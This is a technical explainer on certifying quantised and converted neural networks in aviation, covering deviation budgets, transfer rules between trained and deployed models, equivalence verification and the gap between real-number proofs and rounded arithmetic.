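| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations | Rounding that depends on the hardware and compiler |
| SL3 | The use of registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding rule | None, so ε = 0 |

Higher levels lower ε, so the trained model needs less reserve, but they take more work to reach. Valot and colleagues cite an earlier project that tried to replicate a collision-avoidance network bit for bit and found that this took a lot of work. But if the trained model has no reserve, the applicant must replicate it bit for bit.

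### The helicopter weight estimator

The main example, the helicopter weight estimator, uses 20 input values at each of 16 time steps. Valot and colleagues tested the trained model on 4,288 samples and calculated the permitted deviation for eight metrics.

| Metric | Trained model | Limit | Permitted deviation ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
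| Mean squared error | 0.005 | at most 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Mean absolute percentage error (as a fraction) | 0.079 | at most 0.09 | 0.009 |
| R² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |
| Explained variance score | 0.849 | at least 0.83 | 0.013 |
| Variance of the error | 0.005 | at most 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Bias (average error) | −0.017 | at most 0.03 in size | 0.012 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for. It leaves the smallest margin, so every output of the deployed model must stay within 0.008 of the trained model's.

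Five number formats met this condition: 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit floating point (FP64, FP32 and FP16), and 16-bit and 14-bit integers (INT16 and INT14). The FP32 version met it both on a server and as generated C code on an embedded processor. The 12-bit and 10-bit integer formats (INT12 and INT10) failed, as did BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with 8 significant binary digits instead of FP16's 11.

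The second example, the helicopter loads network, has three layers and a simpler structure. Its R² on 2,000 samples was 0.821 against a limit of 0.8, which gave a permitted deviation of 0.015. FP32, FP16 and INT16 passed, and the FP32 result again held on the embedded processor. BF16 and the three shorter integer formats failed. However, the paper lists the largest deviation for both BF16 and INT14 as 0.01, which is within the permitted 0.015. It may have cut off digits instead of rounding.

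### Is the budget for squared errors large enough?

The calculation for R² has a more serious problem. Let e be the trained model's error on a sample and d the deviation that the conversion adds. The deployed model's squared error is then

(e + d)² = e² + 2ed + d²

The budget has to cover the average of 2ed + d². The average of d² is at most ε². The paper's appendix limits the average of ed to ε times the size of the bias, which is the average of e after positive and negative errors cancel. This limit is correct if the conversion shifts every output by the same amount, but deviations can also vary in sign from sample to sample, and then the average of ed can exceed the limit.

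Suppose two samples have errors of +0.1 and −0.1, so the bias is zero and the mean squared error is 0.01. If the conversion adds +0.01 to the first output and −0.01 to the second, the errors become +0.11 and −0.11, and the mean squared error rises by 0.0021. The printed formula allows for an increase of only ε², or 0.0001.

In the worst case, each deviation has the same sign as the existing error, so the budget needs the mean absolute error (MAE) instead of the bias:

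g = ε² + 2ε · MAE

For the weight estimator, the mean absolute error is 0.053, about three times the size of the bias. Since R² equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values, the published figures imply a variance of about 0.031. R² can fall by 0.011 before it reaches its limit, so the mean squared error can rise by about 0.00035. The two formulas then give different margins:

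- With the bias, ε² + 0.034ε = 0.00035, so ε is about 0.008.
- With the mean absolute error, ε² + 0.106ε = 0.00035, so ε is about 0.003.

The same correction reduces the loads network's margin from 0.015 to about 0.003. The table compares the published verdicts with those for the corrected margins.

| Format | Weight estimator: largest deviation | Published verdict | Corrected verdict | Loads network: largest deviation | Published verdict | Corrected verdict |
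|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.0000007 | Pass | Pass | 0.0000007 | Pass | Pass |
| INT16 | 0.0004 | Pass | Pass | 0.002 | Pass | Pass |
| INT14 | 0.002 | Pass | Pass | 0.01 | Fail | Fail |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Pass | Too close to call | 0.002 | Pass | Pass |
| BF16 | 0.02 | Fail | Fail | 0.01 | Fail | Fail |
| INT12 | 0.02 | Fail | Fail | 0.03 | Fail | Fail |
| INT10 | 0.03 | Fail | Fail | 0.1 | Fail | Fail |

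Only the verdict for FP16 in the weight estimator changes. Its largest deviation and the corrected margin are both about 0.003 after rounding, so the published figures don't show which is larger. The format may still be adequate, since rounding errors are unlikely to add to the network's existing errors on every sample. Anyone with the labelled samples could check by calculating R² for the FP16 version directly, but that would repeat the test on the deployed model, which the method was meant to avoid.

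The derivation for the explained variance score also assumes that the average deviation tends to zero as the number of samples grows. A conversion that shifts all outputs in one direction would violate this assumption, so engineers should check the average deviation as well as the largest one.

### What a measured margin leaves open

Valot and colleagues measured the deviations on the test inputs and left a proof for future work. If the 4,288 samples were independent and none deviated by more than ε, we could be 95% confident that at most 0.07% of inputs in service would do so. Samples from the same flight resemble one another, so the true limit is probably higher.

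If an overflow moved the output by 1 on even 0.07% of inputs, the mean squared error would rise by about 0.0007, which is twice the increase allowed for the weight estimator. Average performance on the test set therefore does not automatically carry over to service, even when every test sample passed.

The paper suggests that the ML model description should state both ε and a permitted probability of exceeding it. It also questions whether the test set is the right sample for this purpose. Designers choose test data to represent normal flights, but the largest deviations may come from unusual inputs that push intermediate values towards the limits of the number format. Such inputs are easy to add because they need no labels.

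### Classes and boxes

A classifier's accuracy does not change smoothly with its outputs, so Valot and colleagues try several values of ε, calculate the lowest accuracy that deviations of each size could cause, and interpolate between the results. Interpolation can slightly overestimate the lowest accuracy, because accuracy falls in steps, one image at a time. Using the result for the next larger ε tried avoids this overestimate.

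For an object detector, they apply the deviation to the corners of each box. The usual measure of a box's quality is its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A detection normally counts as correct only if its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

Suppose the correct box around a distant aircraft is 20 by 12 pixels, and the trained model's box starts at the same corner but measures 18 by 10. The IoU is 180/240, or 0.75. If the conversion can shorten each side by one pixel, the IoU may fall to 153/240, or 0.64. If both boxes are ten times as wide and tall, the same one-pixel deviation lowers the IoU only from 0.75 to 0.74. A single ε for all boxes is therefore much stricter for distant aircraft, and an average over all box sizes could hide the larger loss for distant aircraft.

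### From the deployed model back to the trained model

The same inequalities also carry results from the deployed model to the trained one, because the distance between two outputs is the same in either order. If the deployed model meets the limit R − g and its outputs stay within ε of the trained model's, the trained model meets the limit R. For example, if the deployed model has a mean absolute error of 0.060 and ε is 0.001, the trained model's mean absolute error is at most 0.061 on the same samples.

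This symmetry gives three transfer rules, for error rates, class decisions and robustness. Each works in both directions.

#### Error rates

Two models' error rates differ by at most the rate at which the models disagree. To see why, suppose each answer is simply right or wrong. When both models are right or both are wrong, they contribute equally to the two error rates. A difference can come only from inputs on which one model is right and the other is wrong, and on those inputs the models disagree. Therefore

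|E_out(f̂) − E_out(T f̂)| ≤ P(f̂(x) ≠ T f̂(x))

The team can measure the right-hand side without knowing the correct answers, by running both models on unlabelled images from the operating conditions and counting the disagreements. If it finds none in 30,000 independent images, the zero-failure calculation used for testing the deployed model gives a disagreement rate of at most 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence.

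Suppose a test on the target has shown with 99.9% confidence that the deployed detector's error rate is between 4% and 6%, and a comparison has shown with 95% confidence that the trained and deployed models disagree on at most 0.01% of images. The trained model's error rate is then between 3.99% and 6.01%. The chances of the two results being wrong add up to at most 5.1%, so the combined confidence is at least 94.9%. If the comparison used about 69,000 images and found no disagreements, the combined confidence would be at least 99.8%.

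The rule is cautious. For Rane's 8-bit ResNet-50, it would allow for an accuracy difference of 4.07 percentage points, but the measured difference was 0.15 points. Without labels, the team cannot know how many corrected errors offset new ones. The rule is therefore most useful for high-precision conversions, which rarely change a decision.

The trained and deployed versions of a detector will almost never output exactly the same boxes, so the team needs to define what counts as disagreement. Alternatively, it can measure error with any distance m that obeys the triangle inequality. The two models' average errors then differ by at most the average distance between their outputs.

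#### Class decisions

A class decision carries over if the highest score leads every other score by more than 2ε, where ε is the most that the conversion can change any single score. In the worst case, the conversion lowers the highest score by ε and raises the runner-up by ε, which narrows the lead by 2ε. If the scores for "rotorcraft" and "drone" are 0.52 and 0.47 and ε is 0.01, the lead of 0.05 exceeds 2ε, so both models choose "rotorcraft". If ε is 0.03, the models might choose different classes.

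A comparison with a fixed threshold needs a margin of only ε, because the threshold is the same in both models. If the detector reports an aircraft when its confidence is above 0.5, a confidence of 0.501 is guaranteed to stay above the threshold with ε = 0.0005 but could fall below it with ε = 0.003.

The team can measure the margins on either model. The share of images with a margin of 2ε or less is an upper limit on the rate of disagreement, provided ε holds for all the images. The team can also examine these images individually.

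#### Robustness

A robustness result makes a claim about every input in a region, for instance every image that differs from a given image x by a small amount of noise. Suppose the deployed model's output changes by less than s anywhere in the region. For any other image x′ in the region, the change in the trained model's output satisfies

‖f̂(x′) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ‖f̂(x′) − T f̂(x′)‖ + ‖T f̂(x′) − T f̂(x)‖ + ‖T f̂(x) − f̂(x)‖

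The middle term is less than s. If the conversion changes each output by at most ε, the two outer terms sum to at most 2ε, so the trained model's output changes by less than s + 2ε.

The first term on the right contains x′, which can be any image in the region. The result therefore carries over only if ε holds throughout the region, and comparing the two models at tested points does not establish that. One tile for the traffic detector contains 786,432 colour values. If each can stay the same or change by one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁶⁴³² possible images, and a test covers almost none of them. An untested image might push an activation beyond the range the developers set during quantisation, and the deployed model would clip that activation.

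Random sampling within the region supports a weaker claim. If the models stay within ε on 30,000 randomly disturbed images, the team can say that at most one random disturbance in 10,000 exceeds ε. That may be enough for sensor noise, which is roughly random, but not for an input designed to mislead the network.

### When does an applicant need the backward direction?

To show that the aircraft is safe, an applicant that has completely verified the deployed model does not need a result for the trained model. Carrying a result back from the deployed model to the trained model is useful when a rule requires evidence about the trained model, or when the applicant wants to reuse it on other hardware.

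EASA's 2024 guidance includes such evidence among its objectives. For the trained model, it lists generalisation bounds, performance on the test set, stability and robustness. For the inference model, it lists performance, stability and robustness again. It also allows applicants to obtain generalisation bounds from a large test set. An applicant can run that test on the target and use the measured disagreement between the two models to bound the trained model's error. If the trained model's error rate in service is at most 6.01% and its error on the training data is 2%, its generalisation gap is at most 4.01 percentage points.

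The authority may not accept this route for the trained-model objectives, so it is best to settle this before the tests begin. The guidance may also change, since EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026.

The route also reduces the need to trust the training environment. As with reproducible training, agreement between two different platforms is evidence against a fault in either one, but weaker evidence against a mistake they share, such as an error in a common preprocessing program. The tool that compares the outputs must also be trustworthy, because it could fail to report a disagreement.

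An applicant that tests the network on one computer and later wants to install it on another can carry the error rate back to the trained model and then forward to the new version, adding the rate at which each deployed version disagrees with the trained model. Comparing the two deployed versions directly gives a tighter limit but requires access to both computers at once. If the applicant keeps the trained model's outputs on a fixed set of images, it can compare any later version with them, even after the first computer has gone out of production.

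An applicant cannot count one result twice. If the applicant has carried an error rate over from the trained model to the deployed model, carrying it back adds no evidence about either model.

### Proving that two networks stay close

The robustness rule needs a value of ε that holds throughout a region, and only a mathematical argument can supply one. EASA expects that showing the preservation of a model's properties will require specific verification methods, such as formal ones. Formal equivalence checking proves a statement about two networks for every input in a given set. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, work with two definitions:

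- Two networks f₁ and f₂ are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ stays below ε for every x in the set.
- They are Top-1 equivalent if they choose the same class for every x in the set.

Networks can be ε-equivalent without being Top-1 equivalent, because a tiny deviation is enough to change the class when two scores are almost equal.

For networks with ReLU functions, both problems are coNP-complete. If someone finds an input on which the networks differ too much, anyone can check it quickly, but no known method can rule out such inputs in polynomial time for every pair of networks. Practical tools therefore calculate limits that are guaranteed to contain the true difference between the networks, and are designed to keep those limits narrow.

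#### Following the difference through the layers

Calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other gives very wide limits on the difference between their outputs, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose quantisation changes a weight from 0.3 to 0.2992, and the input x lies between 0 and 6. The original product lies between 0 and 1.8, and the quantised one between 0 and about 1.795. Subtracting these ranges gives a possible difference of up to 1.8, but the true difference is 0.0008x, which is never more than 0.0048.

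Differential verification follows the difference itself. Let Δ be the difference between the two networks' values on entering a layer, x₂ the second network's value, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b₁ and b₂ the added constants. The difference on leaving the layer, before the ReLU function, is

w₁Δ + (w₁ − w₂)x₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term scales the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference this layer introduces. If the next layer's weights are 2 and 1.99 in the two models, the example's difference grows to at most 2 × 0.0048 + 0.01 × 1.795, or about 0.028. Subtracting the two models' separate ranges would give a limit of 3.6.

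The ReLU function is harder to handle because its effect on the difference depends on the signs of the two values. If both values are certain to be positive, the difference stays the same, and if both are certain to be negative, it becomes zero. If the tool cannot determine the signs, it must use a wider limit. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, distinguishes nine combinations and needs an additional approximation of the difference in three of them.

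VeryDiff represents the possible values as zonotopes, each a central value plus a weighted sum of variables that range from −1 to 1. Both networks and their difference share the variables that describe the input, so the calculation retains the relationship between them. If the final bounds on the difference are too wide to prove equivalence, VeryDiff splits the set of inputs in half and tries each half separately. It is not guaranteed to reach an answer for every pair of networks, but any equivalence it proves is correct for the networks as mathematical functions.

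The method works best if the two networks have the same structure and similar weights, as they do after most quantisation and some pruning. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speed was more than ten times that of the competing tool in eight of nine comparisons, and 4.5 times in the ninth.

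#### Equivalence of decisions

Tracking the difference between two networks does not help prove Top-1 equivalence, which means that both choose the same class. When the first network's scores are tied, even a narrow limit on the difference cannot prove this, because any deviation could break the tie differently. Teuber and colleagues add that Top-1 equivalence is usually impossible to prove over a large part of the input space, since pruning always changes some decisions.

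They propose a weaker property that requires the same class only where the original network's confidence is at least δ, a chosen value of 50% or more. The usual softmax function turns scores into confidences, and a confidence of δ implies that the leading score is ahead of every other score by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, the lead is about 2.2, so by the 2ε rule the class carries over if every score changes by less than 1.1. If scores change by at most 0.01, the same calculation shows that the class carries over for every input with a confidence above 50.5%. VeryDiff proved this kind of equivalence in more than four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN.

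For a traffic detector, the value of such a proof depends on which images receive a confidence below δ. If distant aircraft usually receive a confidence of 60% and the proof covers only confidences of 90% or more, it excludes most distant aircraft, where a proof is needed most.

#### Related uses of the same calculation

The calculation extends to other changes that conversion makes. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) adapts VeryDiff to networks whose activation functions are replaced by polynomials, which computers can evaluate on encrypted data. The deviation after each replacement is at most the incoming deviation times the original function's steepest slope, plus the polynomial's error. For the sigmoid function, whose slope is at most 0.25, an incoming deviation of 0.01 and a polynomial error of 0.001 give a deviation of at most 0.0035. The same reasoning could cover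 code generators that approximate exponentials.

Other tools are designed for compressed networks. Teuber and colleagues mention QEBVerif, which handles quantised networks. *SimCert* (2026) also analyses the original and compressed networks together, but its certificate is probabilistic. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof.

Proving robustness over a large region is a similar problem, but with one network and two different inputs. In the formula for a layer, w₁ and w₂ are equal, and Δ starts as the disturbance instead of zero. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calculates limits on this difference layer by layer. But developers cannot just change the starting value in an equivalence checker. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that straightforward adaptations of VeryDiff produce limits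 that are wrong or too wide. With a correct tool, an applicant could prove that one model is robust and that the two models are ε-equivalent, then use the robustness rule to cover the other model.

#### How large can the networks be?

Memory and input splitting both limit the size of network that these proofs can handle. A zonotope needs one number for each combination of an input variable and a neuron. If every colour value in a tile can vary, a layer with 100,000 neurons needs about 79 billion numbers, or 315 gigabytes in 32-bit format. The tool needs that much for each network and again for the difference, and uncertain ReLU functions add further variables. Splitting does not solve the problem, because halving the range of just 20 inputs creates about a million regions. The method in this form is therefore impractical for a traffic detector with 100 million weights, unless the proof covers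 only small regions in which most pixels stay fixed. Such regions need much less memory because VeryDiff omits the variables for fixed inputs.

The two helicopter networks are much smaller, but VeryDiff suits only one of them. The loads estimator has ordinary layers with ReLU functions, the structure VeryDiff is designed for, so it is a good candidate for replacing the measured ε with a proven one. The weight estimator has recurrent layers with other activation functions and would need a different tool or an extension of VeryDiff.

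Even a successful proof compares two mathematical functions in exact real arithmetic. It accounts for changed weights, but not for the rounding of intermediate results on the target unless the tool models that rounding too. An applicant therefore has to add a limit on the target's rounding error to the proven ε before using ε in any of the transfer rules. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this rounding problem for deployed networks.

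## Does a formal proof about a neural network hold for the deployed code?

Most formal proofs about neural networks, including equivalence proofs, describe functions on real numbers. A proof holds for the deployed program only if it models the program's arithmetic or leaves enough margin for rounding. Accounting for the arithmetic can be worthwhile because a proof covers every input in a region, including rare ones that no test set would contain.

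### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier takes a network f and a property of the form

x ∈ D ⇒ f(x) ∈ P

where D is a set of inputs and P is a set of acceptable outputs. To prove that an image classifier is robust, a developer lets D be all images whose colour values each lie within a small distance of a given image's, and lets P be all outputs that name the same class. For a collision-avoidance network with a handful of inputs, D can be a whole range of encounters, such as all those in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. P can then exclude the advice "clear of conflict".

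The verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in D with an unacceptable output), or stops without a result. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the main methods. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 0.4), h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x), y = h₁ + h₂

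The requirement is that y never exceeds 2. Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through each step:

1. 2x − 0.4 lies between −0.4 and 1.6, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.6.
2. 0.5 − x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. y therefore lies between 0 and 2.1.

The limit of 2.1 is correct but too high to prove the requirement. It combines the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 1, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 0, although both neurons receive the same x.

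Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping x in the formula. Between −0.4 and 1.6, the ReLU curve never rises above the line joining its two endpoints, which gives h₁ ≤ 1.6x. The same construction gives h₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding the two gives y ≤ 0.5 + 1.1x, which is at most 1.6, and this proves the requirement.

Exact solvers instead split the problem into cases. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function whose maximum is easy to find.

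| h₁ | h₂ | Possible x | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Active | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 |
| Active | Active | 0.2 to 0.5 | x + 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.5 to 1 | 2x − 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | 0 | None |

Two neurons have four combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for the most common networks and properties. As with equivalence checking, no known method can decide this in polynomial time for every network.

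The best current tools combine bounds with case-splitting, a strategy called branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole region and split it only if the bounds are too wide. In the example, interval propagation succeeds after one split at x = 0.5, because y is then at most 1.1 in the left half and 1.6 in the right half.

### From Reluplex to networks with 138 million parameters

Aircraft collision avoidance was an early realistic test case for researchers. ACAS X is the planned successor to today's traffic collision avoidance system, and ACAS Xu is its version for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers compute the best advisory for each possible encounter in advance and store the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the unreduced tables at hundreds of gigabytes, while current avionics computers have a few hundred megabytes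 of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table.

The ACAS Xu prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the encounter and outputs a score for each of five advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first constraint solver of its type designed for deep neural networks, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to. Some of the checks took days, and others did not finish.

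The same checks are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual comparison of verifiers, which tested four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, so about a quarter of the checks exposed a fault in the prototype networks.

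The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. The table gives its results on six groups of problems.

| Network | Input values | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing-life estimators | 400 to 800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
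| Small object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, more than the traffic detector is likely to need, so the number of parameters alone no longer rules out a proof. The size of the input region and how the network was trained matter at least as much. The same tool left 40 of 200 problems undecided on two image classifiers with fewer than 4 million parameters each.

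The small object detector is the closest match to the traffic detector's task. A proof shows that, under any permitted disturbance, at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. But its images are only 52 by 52 pixels, and a traffic detector tile has about 97 times as many colour values. The Collins Aerospace network takes inputs the size of those tiles, but all six of its problems ended in counterexamples, which are usually much easier to find than proofs.

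Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The competition included classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that its answer stayed correct for 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An applicant would find it hard to justify that loss of accuracy on unaltered images in a traffic detector.

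### Can an applicant trust the verifier?

In the competition, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The organisers counted no wrong answers from five of the 13 tools, one from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These totals also include cases where a tool reported that a property fails but gave no valid counterexample.

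Some errors may have gone unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so an authority should not accept its 200 proofs without a further check.

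Since a verifier cannot insert an error into the airborne software, one of the less strict criteria for tool qualification should apply. Qualification would take less work if the verifier output its proof in a form that a much smaller program could check, because the applicant would then need to qualify only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

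Separate checking would also suit tools that have no conventional development record. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second with no answer counted as wrong. Checking each proof would be more practical than working out why every line of such a program is there.

### The gap between real and rounded arithmetic

A property can hold in real arithmetic but fail in code. For example, some networks use the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), in place of ReLU. Its output never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 larger. A verifier could correctly prove that the mathematical function never decreases, and the program would still violate that property.

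Verifiers also round their calculations, so careful developers make them round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The final interval is then certain to contain the exact real-number result. *No Soundness in the Real World* calls this guarantee theoretical soundness. A verifier is practically sound only if the interval also contains every output the deployed program can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, even for a program that only adds numbers.

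The paper's experiments used deliberately manipulated versions of a handwritten-digit classifier. Two of these networks, with their weights unchanged, were 98.11% accurate in some of eight computing environments and 0.11% accurate in others. The environments differed in software library, processor and number of images per batch. Two further networks changed in the same way between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. None of the ten verifier configurations tested was practically sound, and each missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of its tests.

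Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce networks like these, so the experiments do not show how often proofs about ordinarily trained networks fail in deployment. The experiments matter most to an applicant who gets weights from an outside supplier, because a proof about the mathematical function would not reveal this kind of deliberate tampering.

For ordinary networks, a comparison by Manino and colleagues suggests the gap is usually small. They translated six networks from earlier competitions into C and reran the counterexamples that real-number verifiers had found. Violations also occurred in the C programs for 206 of 208 properties. The researchers had no similar way to check the properties that verifiers reported as proved, which are the ones an applicant relies on.

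Rounding also causes disputes in the competition. A counterexample may violate a property by so little that one program confirms it and another does not. The organisers now run every counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that, under any such rule, borderline results still depend on the implementation.

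*No Soundness in the Real World* identifies a case in which bound propagation is practically sound. The program must always perform its operations in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same precision and rounding. Plain C code on a single processor core can meet the first condition if the compiler does not rearrange the calculation. A GPU library that changes the order from run to run fails this condition, and according to the paper, no verifier is known to be sound for such an environment.

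### Verifying the C program directly

Software verifiers avoid the gap in principle because they analyse the program instead of the mathematical network. Engineers already use these tools on conventional code, and many of the tools model floating-point arithmetic at the level of individual bits. To test whether they can handle neural networks, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program has a property to verify. The researchers established in advance whether the property holds or, for some of the larger networks, took the answer from earlier verification results. About half of the properties hold.

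They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes for each program. On average, a tool gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. The tools differed greatly:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| Average of all eight | 99 | 28 | 785 |

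Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in every category with complete networks. For 296 problems about small control networks with two hidden layers, the average was 3%, and only CBMC solved any of them. No tool solved any problems in the category based on networks that predict how physical systems move.

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but do not certify an unsafe program. One tool, PeSCo, declared ten faulty programs safe. Many errors involved mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifier did not have. Supplying the code for these functions removed almost all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka, but barely increased the number of correct ones.

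Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but made ten mistakes, while the 2026 version solved only 114 but made no mistakes. Software verifiers can therefore help an applicant check individual functions and layers, but they cannot yet prove properties of a complete detector.

### Adding a margin for rounding

An applicant can keep the faster real-number verifier and have it prove a slightly stricter limit than the requirement. In the two-neuron example, the proven maximum is 1.6 and the required limit is 2, so the program's output stays within the limit if its rounding error ε is at most 0.4. The actual rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is less than a millionth.

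For a larger network, engineers can calculate ε one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron adds n products wᵢxᵢ, and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most u. The error in the computed sum is then at most about

n · u · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|

Each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, whatever order the processor adds them in. The limit therefore holds for every order, which addresses the main difficulty with GPUs. For 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000006. With 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006.

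This calculation assumes that engineers know which arithmetic the target uses. If a GPU library switches to TF32 without warning, the switch can add an error of about 0.1. Winograd convolution also needs a separate formula.

The limit grows quickly with depth. If the absolute values of the weights entering a neuron add up to 10, an error of 0.006 in every input can become 0.06 in its output, and after two more such layers it can reach 6. Real errors partly cancel and seldom approach this worst case, but a proof has to allow for it. Geyer and colleagues found the same growth when they calculated a limit for ResNet-18. A rounding margin is therefore practical for shallow control networks, but deep image networks need methods that give a tighter limit, or different arithmetic.

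### Verifying the quantised network

Sums in an 8-bit network are exact unless they overflow, so an applicant can verify the integer network directly, with no separate allowance for quantisation. But the verifier must model requantisation exactly as the target's routine performs it.

Modelling rounding exactly adds many more cases. A ReLU has two linear pieces, but rounding to an 8-bit code produces a staircase with up to 256 levels. Enclosing each staircase between two straight lines makes the problem easier but widens the bounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative, because its rounding error has a known limit at each step.

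The traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition use an extreme form of quantisation in which most weights are either +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. At most nine could therefore have been true, so the lack of proofs is little evidence of whether the tools can prove properties that hold. The counterexamples do show that these heavily quantised classifiers were easy to mislead.

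### Reusing a proof after a small change

A verifier spends much of its time finding a useful way to split the input region. If developers record the splits, they can try them on a slightly different network and recalculate only the bounds.

In the two-neuron example, suppose conversion changes 2x − 0.4 to 1.98x − 0.39. The recorded split at x = 0.5 still works, because interval propagation gives a maximum of 1.1 in the left half and 1.59 in the right half. If one half had failed, the verifier would have needed to split only that half further. MUC-G4 similarly reuses information from the original proof to verify compressed networks.

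Reusing old splits is safe because the tool checks every bound again for the new weights, so a split that no longer fits slows verification but cannot produce a false proof. The method works better for conversion, which changes each weight a little, than for retraining, which can change the weights completely.

If the original proof has enough margin, developers can use an equivalence proof instead of repeating it. The latest version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for writing properties, lets a property refer to several networks, so developers can state equivalence in a standard form.

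### A trial on bearing life

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on an aviation neural network in a joint project that ended in 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the results. The network uses sensor data to estimate the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, which helps maintenance staff on the ground. The partners applied formal methods to the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and used statistical techniques to help assess data quality.

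Collins also submitted three bearing-life networks to the verification competition, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. The accompanying properties show what an engineer can specify for such a system:

- Robustness: the estimate must stay within limits when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain inputs rise or fall, so that a bearing with stronger signs of wear does not receive a longer life.
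- If-then rules: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

EASA concluded that formal methods can support several certification objectives, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger models. That development has largely happened for the bearing networks, since seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026. They found counterexamples to 17 properties, which gives engineers specific inputs to investigate.

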